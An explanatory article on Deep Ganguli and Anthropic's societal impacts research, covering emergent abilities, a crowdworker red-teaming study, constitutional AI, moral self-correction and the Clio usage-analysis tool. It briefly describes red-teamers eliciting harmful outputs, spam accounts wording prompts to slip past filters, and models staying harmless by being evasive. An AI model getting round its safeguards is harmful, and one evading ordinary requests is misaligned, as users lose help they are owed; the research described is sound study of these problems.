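# Deep Ganguli's interviews and talks on Anthropic's societal impacts research

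## Deep Ganguli, his team and the record of what he has said

Deep Ganguli is a research scientist at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He founded its societal impacts team, a small group that studies how AI affects individuals and society. In interviews and talks, he has mostly discussed how hard it is to predict what a new model will do, whose values it should follow, how people use Claude, and why a company should publish findings that embarrass it.

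A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and Claude is one. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give answers like the ones they rated more highly. Anthropic also trains Claude's behaviour using a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Because people have to rate the answers and write the principles, technical choices about training are also choices about values. Ganguli's team started working on this problem early.

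### From neuroscience to Anthropic

Ganguli earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. The oldest papers on his homepage, from 2010 and 2014, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and in the journal *Neural Computation*. He also lists Starfish, a set of open-source tools that help biologists read gene and protein activity from images. Before joining Anthropic, he was the founding research director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI.

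He held the Stanford post in May 2020, when the AI company OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Field (2025), in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the societal impacts team for the technology site The Verge, describes his alarm on a night during lockdown. GPT-3 could do things he had not thought possible for AI, and the paper's scaling data gave no sign that progress was slowing. He imagined the trend continuing for five years, thought through the social consequences, and decided that he had to get involved. Field paraphrases all of this and does not quote him directly about that night. The phrase "potentially 10 times more advanced" is also Field's own, and apparently treats a tenfold increase in parameters as a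 tenfold increase in ability.

Field then writes that Jack Clark, a friend of Ganguli's and formerly OpenAI's policy director, wanted to hire him at Anthropic to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people". This must have been more than half a year after the GPT-3 paper, although a quick reading of the profile suggests a matter of weeks. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei says that seven people who left OpenAI together founded the company at the beginning of 2021. Clark was one of the co-founders, although Field writes that he "had joined" the company.

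Ganguli probably moved later still. In December 2025 he spoke of "my whole four years" at Anthropic, which would put his arrival around the end of 2021. In the meantime he had worked on the subject that alarmed him. He lists himself as last author, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher, of a February 2021 paper on the capabilities, limitations and societal impact of large language models. The 2020 story explains his motive well enough but is a poor guide to the timing, since perhaps eighteen months passed between his alarm and the new job.

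### A team of nine

Ganguli was at first the team's only member, when Anthropic was purely a research lab with no product. His first hire was Esin Durmus, whose interests spanned computer science and linguistics. She joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. The team consisted of Ganguli, Durmus and Alex Tamkin when it began a joint project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wanted the public to have a say in how AI behaves. The nonprofit's co-founder Saffron Huang joined Anthropic in 2024. Kunal Handa, who had been studying how babies learn concepts, got his job by sending Tamkin a cold email. By December 2025, Field counted nine people on the team, in a company of more than 2,000.

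Ganguli's team studies how AI systems affect the people who use them, including effects that nobody had listed as a danger and effects that may turn out to be good. It has published on persuasion, discrimination, elections and jobs. This work differs from that of an ordinary safety team, which nearly every large AI company employs to block specific, known harms, such as the use of a model for scams or for help with biological weapons. Some of the effects Ganguli's team studies, such as a gradual shift in how people form political opinions, may involve no single bad conversation that a filter could catch.

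Miles McCain, a research engineer on the societal impacts team, described to Field a project from late 2024 on how people might misuse Claude around elections. His team built the testing infrastructure and ran periodic analyses, and the safety team used the results to decide what to work on first. This arrangement gives the researchers influence over priorities but not control of the product, and most of them told Field they would like their findings to be used more inside the company.

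Field also writes that the team has no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. That may well be right, but competitors have had people working on these questions, even if they did not set up a standing group with a remit as broad as Ganguli's. Zoë Hitzig, one of a group of new hires Anthropic announced in March 2026, had previously studied the social and economic impacts of AI at OpenAI.

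### The case for "team science"

Ganguli wants this work done as "team science", in which people with different backgrounds, training and perspectives all work on the same problem. He told Field that academia can be close to the opposite: "everyone with the same training working on a variety of different problems". At Stanford he sometimes had trouble getting others to work his way, and he blamed the university model more than the people.

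The subject might call for such a group because its questions require several kinds of expertise. Finding out whether a chatbot changes how people vote, for instance, requires processing a very large number of conversations, measuring political opinion, and building the software that connects the two. A doctoral student, who must produce their own thesis, is badly placed to do all three and has little reason to spend years on the software.

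He has used the argument to recruit Handa and Huang, who were each choosing between his team and graduate school at MIT. Ganguli asked them what they hoped to accomplish in a doctorate, and by his account they named things his team was already working on. He told them they could do the same work at Anthropic alongside engineers, designers and product managers, whereas in academia they would be "lone wolf-ing it". They worried most about whether a company would let them publish unwelcome results, and he told them that, in his experience, Anthropic had so far.

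There are two claims here, and they do not seem equally strong. The first, that mixed teams do better work on problems like these, is plausible, but a mixed team doesn't have to be at a company. Universities assemble them too, and the evidence that they do it badly is one person's experience at one university. The accounts of how well it works at Anthropic also come from people who took the job. The profile doesn't include anyone who heard the pitch and chose the doctorate instead.

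The second claim concerns access. Ganguli values being able to study usage data and privileged information that he could not see from outside the company. A university has no obvious way to provide this, however well it organises its researchers. The gap has since narrowed a little. By November 2026 Anthropic had run a pilot that gave external researchers aggregate data on real-world use of Claude. But aggregate data suits some questions much better than others, and Anthropic still decides who receives it.

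### Where the team stands in late 2026

In 2026 Ganguli's Societal Impacts team became part of the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to study the consequences of powerful AI and report on them publicly. The Institute launched on 11 March, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Clark, who had recruited Ganguli, leads it. In its announcement Anthropic said that the Institute would bring together and expand three existing teams: Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute's initial staff at around 30.

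The Societal Impacts team is probably still part of the Institute, although the evidence is mostly the March announcement. The Institute's website lists four research areas, not teams. One covers how AI systems behave "in the wild", including the values they express, which is close to what Ganguli's group has studied since 2023. At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed Societal Impacts and economics as separate teams.

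Ganguli's 2025 remarks about jobs predate that separation and describe his own team's research. He was last author of the first report in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on which work tasks people use Claude for, and in December 2025 his team still included researchers on economic questions. The Index now sits with the economics team, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, speaks publicly for that team, and by late 2026 a question about jobs would go first to him. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience in September that his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards augmenting workers instead of replacing them.

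Societal Impacts still has a broad remit. Anthropic earlier described it as a technical research team that explored how people use AI in the real world and worked closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. As of November 2026, Anthropic says the team measures Claude's effect on how people "think, work, and relate to one another", interviews users directly, and uses the results to change Claude's behaviour. Because this remit includes work, it is not clearly separate from that of the economists. Recent projects include a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI, and an analysis of how much autonomy people give to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

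Much of this follows the direction Ganguli had described a year earlier. He told Field that the team would prioritize the emotional side of people's interactions with Claude over the next six months. It also wanted to combine usage data with surveys and interviews, because usage data don't show what happens after a person leaves the chat. He was also meeting monthly with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and they often discussed how the team could influence the product more.

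It is not certain that Ganguli still leads the team. His homepage describes him as its current leader, but the page is undated and its newest entry is from February 2025. The latest firm evidence is an interview with TIME magazine in early 2026. *Both Sides of Our Mouths*, a summary of the TIME article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, introduces him as the leader of a team that studies Claude's effect on the labour market. That description of the team's work is too narrow, but it does place him at the head of the group. In November 2026, Anthropic's page for the team named no leader. The public evidence supports the claim that he led the team in early 2026, and he may well still do so.

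### Where his own words survive

The press list on Ganguli's homepage records media coverage of research, which does not always quote him. Each of the eleven entries pairs a news outlet or programme with the title of a piece of research. *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, appears beside a paper on how persuasive language models are, which does not mean that Ganguli was a guest. The list also includes Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times column on Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by the public. Roose quotes Clark and another Anthropic employee, Liane Lovitt, but not Ganguli. Some of the coverage does quote him, such as a 2023 *Quanta Magazine* article on abilities that appear unexpectedly in large models.

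Ganguli's homepage lists his role in most of his papers. He is first author on some, last author on many of the team's later ones, and a middle author who contributed evaluations on several others. A sentence from a paper with many authors is not a quotation from him. The guest on The Verge's podcast *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, which followed the Verge profile, was Field, not Ganguli.

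Records of Ganguli's talks are limited. For one talk, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (Ganguli, 2023), the conference website gives only his name and the workshop's name, and the abstract is blank. He has also lectured and appeared in Anthropic's videos. The surviving evidence varies across the occasions below.

| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
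| 2023 | Interview for *Quanta Magazine* | Unexpected abilities in large models | Quotations |
| 2023 | Ganguli's talk at the workshop "Challenges in Deployable Generative AI" | Unknown beyond the workshop's theme | A listing |
| December 2025 | Interview with Field for The Verge | The team's origins, methods and independence | Quotations and paraphrase |
| Early 2026 | Interview with TIME | Anthropic's warnings about jobs and its part in the problem | Quotations, repeated by Hvylya |

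The Verge profile contains far more of Ganguli's views on his own team than the other sources do. But it includes only what the journalist selected from conversations at Anthropic's headquarters, where the company's public relations staff stayed with Field the whole time.

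## Testing models before release, and whose values they follow

In talks and interviews from 2023 and 2024, Ganguli discussed two problems a company faces before releasing a language model. The company cannot list in advance everything the model will be able to do, and it has to choose whose values the model should follow. He was discussing models far weaker than those of late 2026, and one of his examples of a surprising ability was adding three-digit numbers.

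### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

He described the first problem in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023). He said researchers did not know how to tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise, whether smoothly or not. To study a sudden ability "you have to have a case in mind", and nobody knows which abilities or limitations will turn up until they compare models of different sizes. He also said that GPT-3's success on problems it had not been trained on "led me to drop what I was doing and get more involved". Field paraphrased the same story in The Verge more than two years later.

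*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had made the argument behind these remarks a year earlier. It starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power together. As loss falls, average performance across many tasks tends to improve. But a single task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change abruptly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages.

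"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" uses three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have concluded that GPT-3 could not add three-digit numbers.

Companies keep building large models because the smooth curve makes them a fairly safe investment, but some abilities appear suddenly, so the companies don't know exactly what they are building. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a policy memo, summarized this argument. A finished model can also surprise its developers, because some abilities stay hidden until a user types the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but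 players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers call such an ability emergent. Wei, Tay and colleagues define an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford objected that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains their case with multi-digit addition. The usual test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, so a model that gets most of the digits right scores no better than one that writes nonsense. When the Stanford group gave partial credit for correct digits, the models improved gradually as they got larger.

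Some arithmetic shows how this could produce a curve like GPT-3's. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the other digits, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. If *p* were 22%, 43% and 93% for three models of increasing size, their scores on whole answers would be about 1%, 8% and 80%. Accuracy on each digit would have roughly quadrupled, while the score rose about eightyfold.

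Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, has replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is fair from a user's point of view, but the skill may still have been growing in a way someone could have tracked. I think Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the better point, which is that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Ganguli's colleague Alex Tamkin told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics. The article does not quote Ganguli.

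Much of his point would hold even if every jump were an artefact of the metric. A smoother metric helps only people who already know which ability to measure, and he had told Quanta that people often don't. His 2022 paper also describes a harmful ability that grew without any jump. Ganguli and colleagues asked models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had designed the models for and one they think no language model should do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. This bias rose smoothly with model size.

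Researchers had not settled the dispute by late 2026. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with abrupt transitions, but it tested too few models to be sure. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. Part of the trouble is that "emergent" has more than one meaning. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that in an older sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, because its designers specify only a simple structure and a training algorithm. Ganguli's worry depends only on abilities being emergent in this older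 sense, not on their appearing suddenly.

### A lecture in four steps

Only a listing is available for Ganguli's 2023 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, but there are slides from his lecture to a Carnegie Mellon University course on large language models on 19 September 2024. In *alignment and its challenges*, Ganguli (2024) divides aligning a model with human values into four steps: eliciting values from people, training a model on them, measuring the result, and deciding whether to deploy. The slides only outline the lecture, so the details of his case studies have to come from the published research.

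### Eliciting values: the red team

He lists four questions under the first step: what values, whose values, how to elicit them, and how to look after the workers who supply them. His case study is red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave harmfully so that developers can find and measure its faults.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something bad. At every turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers left "harmful" undefined and relied on the crowdworkers, in the words of Ganguli's slide, "to both provoke and judge what harm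 is".

The values in question are therefore those of a rather small and unusual group. Of the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic, and none reported being under 25. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

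The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The harms they found ranged from hate speech and discrimination to subtler unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and attempts to elicit the subtler kind succeeded relatively often. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. That result calls for some caution because it rests on an automated harmlessness score that the RLHF models had been trained to maximise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The hardest systems to attack generated 16 answers and offered the two least harmful, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

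The researchers warned workers about the content, let them choose topics within their own tolerance, and estimated that they paid them at or above California's minimum wage. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a harmful passage and skip it. In a well-being survey, they generally reported low levels of negative emotion.

### Training a model on those values

For the second step, Ganguli explains RLHF using a request to write something slanderous about Jack Sparrow, the film pirate. One answer is a refusal and another insults him, and a person picks the less harmful one. Many such choices are used to train a preference model to predict which answer people would pick, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the preference model scores highly. On one slide he replaces "less harmful" with "more x", where x might be helpful, honest, persuasive, liberal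 or conservative. The algorithm works the same way for all of them, so it doesn't determine which one to train for.

He lists three difficulties. The first is misgeneralization, where a harm missing from the training data may leave the model open to a jailbreak, an attack that gets around its safeguards. The second is myopia. People judge answers with limited time and information, which can teach a model to be short-sighted or sycophantic. The third is resources, since training takes many engineers, chips and trial runs, and is "possibly a dark magic".

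In constitutional AI, a model replaces the human rater and picks whichever answer better fits a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The principles Ganguli cites draw on the UN's declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service, rules for Google DeepMind's Sparrow model, and Anthropic's employees. One principle is to choose the answer that poses "less of an overall threat to humanity".

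*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. That is a real gain, but whose values a model follows then depends on who writes the principles. Ganguli asks "who writes it?" on one of his slides, and in 2023 the answer was mostly Anthropic.

### Measuring the result: moral self-correction

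On measurement, Ganguli asks what to evaluate, how, and who should do it. His first case study tests moral self-correction, a model's ability to produce less biased answers when told to. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers compared answers to a plain question, the same question with an instruction to avoid bias, and a version in which the model also reasoned about how to avoid bias before answering.

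The first experiment used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. When models were given only the question, bias stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters and rose abruptly in larger models. Adding the instruction cut the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and adding both the instruction and reasoning cut it by about 84%.

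These results match what Ganguli told Quanta Magazine. He said that "larger models abruptly become more biased", but that telling them not to rely on stereotypes reduces the bias. The bias score counts discrete choices between answers, so the metric objection could also apply to this abrupt increase in bias.

In the second experiment, models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. Depending on the instruction, the largest model's choices could match real employment statistics or be almost unrelated to them. In the third, the researchers asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, changing only the student's race. Given only the question, the largest model was 3% less likely to favour admitting Black students than white ones. With instruction and reasoning, it was 7% more likely, an over-correction. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which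 outcome is better. The experiments show that an instruction can steer a large model, but they don't settle who should give the instruction.

They concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters, because models of that size follow instructions better and have learned concepts such as stereotyping from their training text. Later papers dispute both the threshold and the explanation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues against the threshold, which was probably specific to one family of models and how Anthropic trained it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tested models' behaviour and internal workings, and found that the models were not morally sensitive and could not use outside feedback effectively. This undermines the explanation more than the measurements, because an instruction can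 lower a model's bias score without the model understanding much about why. The original experiments also did not systematically vary the wording of the prompts, and they covered only American English.

### A constitution written by the public

His second case study on measurement returns to the question of who writes the constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write the rules instead.

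*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Ganguli co-wrote, describes the full method. The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had often given off-topic answers in pilots. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275.

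Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. To choose statements, the researchers multiplied the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups, and the resulting cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 85% support in each group would just about pass, while one with 95% in the first and 50% in the second would score 0.475 and fail.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, since either group can in effect block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. It also drops the hardest questions, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Participants split on that question, and neither side's statement entered the constitution.

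The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained two small models, identical except for their constitutions:

| Measure | Public model compared with the standard model |
|---|---|
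| Language and maths tests | No significant difference |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, rated by people | No significant difference |
| Bias on BBQ | Lower in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance |
| Political views | Similar; both closer to liberals than to conservatives |
| Contentious topics | More likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse |

So public input did not make the model less capable, and may have made it a little less biased. Anthropic called the difference in bias clear but small. It also said it had probably made a mistake by training both models on the same set of prompts, some of which may have been unrelated to the public's principles.

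A bigger gap is that none of these tests shows whether the model followed the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle. On his slides, Ganguli asks how to evaluate two models trained with different constitutions but lists no answer.

### Deciding whether to deploy

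The fourth step appears on the slides only as a heading, "decide to deploy?", with no questions or case study, though Ganguli may have discussed it aloud. The closest written discussion is in the 2022 paper on predictability, where Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers had no shared standards for safe deployment and were, in a sense, "building the plane as it is taking off".

That paper's argument implies that testing before release can never be complete, because the testers don't know every input worth trying. A company therefore also has to watch what happens after release. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine in March 2023, the month Claude launched, that his team was already studying how people used these systems.

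## Measuring how people use Claude without exposing their conversations

After Claude's launch, the best evidence of how people used it was in their conversations, many of which were private. Ganguli told Field that "you can have a ton of insight by having no privacy," or a ton of privacy and no insight. His team built a tool called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to get a useful amount of both.

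Tamkin proposed Clio and built a first version with Ganguli. McCain then built one that could handle millions of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the method in December 2024, with Ganguli as last author. Anthropic later added a note to its own summary, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), that the tool has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

Few public remarks about Clio can be attributed to Ganguli with certainty. He appears with Durmus, McCain and Tamkin in a 47-minute video that accompanied the paper, but Willison (2024), in *Clio*, quotes two passages from the video without naming the speaker. onut (2024), in *Clio*, reproduces passages from the newsletter Platformer's coverage of the tool, but these are the journalist's own description. The trade-off Ganguli described to Field is the clearest statement of his view.

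### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery with twelve employees in Porto, asks Claude in Portuguese for a letter objecting to a rent increase. She gives the bakery's name, its address and its monthly takings.

Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from the conversation. A simple program counts the turns. Claude identifies the language and writes a short summary of the task, with an instruction to omit private information. The summary might be "write a letter to a commercial landlord objecting to a rent increase", and it should leave out the name, the address and the takings.

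Another model then turns the summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands, by assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre. Marta's request ends up with other requests for letters about leases, even if they were worded differently.

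Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Willison reports that the goal was at least 1,000 users per cluster. If only forty people had asked about commercial rent, Clio would leave their cluster out of the results.

If the cluster is large enough, Claude reads a sample of its summaries and writes a description and a title, such as "Draft letters about commercial leases", again leaving out private details. Claude then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

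Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Marta's cluster might sit under "Write business correspondence", which might sit under "Business strategy and operations". An analyst could see the cluster's size and how much of it was in Portuguese, but not Marta's letter. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

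The case for Clio's privacy depends on tests, because these steps give no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, a formal method that limits how much any one person's data can change a result, is hard to apply to written descriptions.

### Testing accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the generated conversations worse.

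Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, so they were probably tidier than real ones. The researchers therefore also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some requests.

To test privacy, the researchers scored 5,000 real conversations from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 2 meant the text could identify a specific group or organisation, such as Marta's bakery. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Every cluster description scored 4 or 5.

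The scorer was again an AI model. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into harmless descriptions, and real leaks could be subtler.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a better test. That year, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack Clio results it was about to publish. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and they could not identify any users. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Anthropic staff had also reviewed every description by hand before release, so the result is evidence for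 the whole process more than for Clio alone.

### Spam accounts and mistaken flags

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Without those changes, staff could not use Clio to find the people misusing Claude. The privacy results above therefore apply only to the research version of the tool.

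In late September 2024, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. Many had asked for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the Platformer journalist thought the prompts had been worded to get past Anthropic's usual filters. Clio still grouped the accounts because it compares meanings rather than looking for matching text. Staff investigated and removed the accounts. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude, and others using one elaborate prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic did not let Clio ban anyone automatically.

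Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were more useful:

| Kind of conversation | The classifiers' mistake |
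|---|---|
| Advice on the user's own CV | Often flagged as harmful |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged as harmful |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Flagged only 60% of the time |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged only 31% of the time |

This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. On a sample of 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84, which is good but not perfect, so some of the disagreements may be Claude's mistakes. Others clearly aren't, since a question about a paladin's armour class is harmless. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for, since Claude may have refused.

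In the video, an unnamed team member described another use, in which staff look for topics where Claude refuses too often, then hire people to write new training examples on those topics without using the original conversations. This protects users, but only narrowly, because Clio limits what analysts see and doesn't restrict what else the company may do with a conversation. As late as June 2025, Anthropic stated in its post on Clio that it did not train Claude on users' conversations by default. The August 2026 version omits that sentence and carries a notice about changes to the consumer terms and privacy policy in August 2025.

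### From conversations to the economy

Clio's first broad survey covered a million conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at 10.4%, and smaller clusters covered dream interpretation, crossword hints and disaster preparedness. A natural next question was how much of this use was for work. Ganguli told Field that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. This led to the Anthropic Economic Index.

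Ganguli explained the method to Axios in February 2025 for *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*. The team took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and used Clio to keep "only conversations that are actually about work". It then sorted them by the occupations their tasks belonged to.

The accompanying paper drew on more data, a total of four million conversations according to Empiricrafting, an economics podcast. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the paper combined several samples and Ganguli was describing the one behind the main results.

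Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly software engineering, made up 37.2% of the queries. Arts, design, entertainment and media came next with 10.3%, much of it writing and editing. The Index classed 57% of use as augmentation, in which a person works on the task with Claude, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task itself.

The 37.2% is a share of conversations, not of jobs. In a group of 100 workers, for example, three might be programmers who each have 20 conversations with Claude in a week, for a total of 60. Fifty others might have two each, for a total of 100, and the remaining 47 might never use Claude. Computing would then account for 60 of the 160 conversations, or 37.5%, although programmers are only 3% of the workers. The percentage would be the same whether all three programmers kept their jobs or lost them.

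The categories also describe tasks, not the people doing them. An accountant who asks for help with a script adds to the computing total. Empiricrafting asks whether a gamer who wants help with a crashing video game is engaged in economic activity at all. The objection is fair, since the request looks much like technical support.

The split between augmentation and automation has a similar problem. A person who asks for a complete report and then spends a day rewriting it may count as automating the task, while someone who exchanges ten messages with Claude and pastes in the result counts as augmentation. Clark told Axios that the distinctions were "subtle and emerging".

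The 57% figure dates from early 2025, when the models were much weaker, and should not be taken as current. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a newer study, in which a Stanford group used Clio to analyze roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction while Claude assisted. In more than half, people delegated something consequential, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Stanford group asked different questions from the Index, so its results don't show a rise from 57%. They do suggest that people often supervise Claude while handing it important work, which a simple division between augmentation and automation can hide.

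### The price of not reading the conversations

All these percentages depend on labels that Claude assigned. Empiricrafting objects that people checked only 150 of the four million conversations. If those 150 were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about eight percentage points, but they would show very little about errors in any one small category.

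The wording of the question matters too. If researchers ask Clio what went wrong in each conversation, Claude has to name a fault even when there may be none. Marta may have got an excellent letter, but Claude might report that it failed to mention local tenancy law. Enough answers like that would produce a cluster about poor legal advice. Anthropic warns outside researchers about this kind of error and recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". It also warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompt is written to favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

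In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic removed all answers to one question from a University of Oxford group's data because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers cannot read the conversations to check. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups first tried theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing. The pilot illustrates the trade-off Ganguli described, in which keeping researchers away from the conversations protects users but makes the findings less reliable.

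The sample has gaps as well. The early results covered only individual users of Claude. The team first published an analysis of business use through Anthropic's API, which connects Claude to other companies' software, in September 2025. People also use other chatbots differently. In WildChat, for instance, Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of requests were for image-generator prompts. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it could also miss a single case of extreme misuse.

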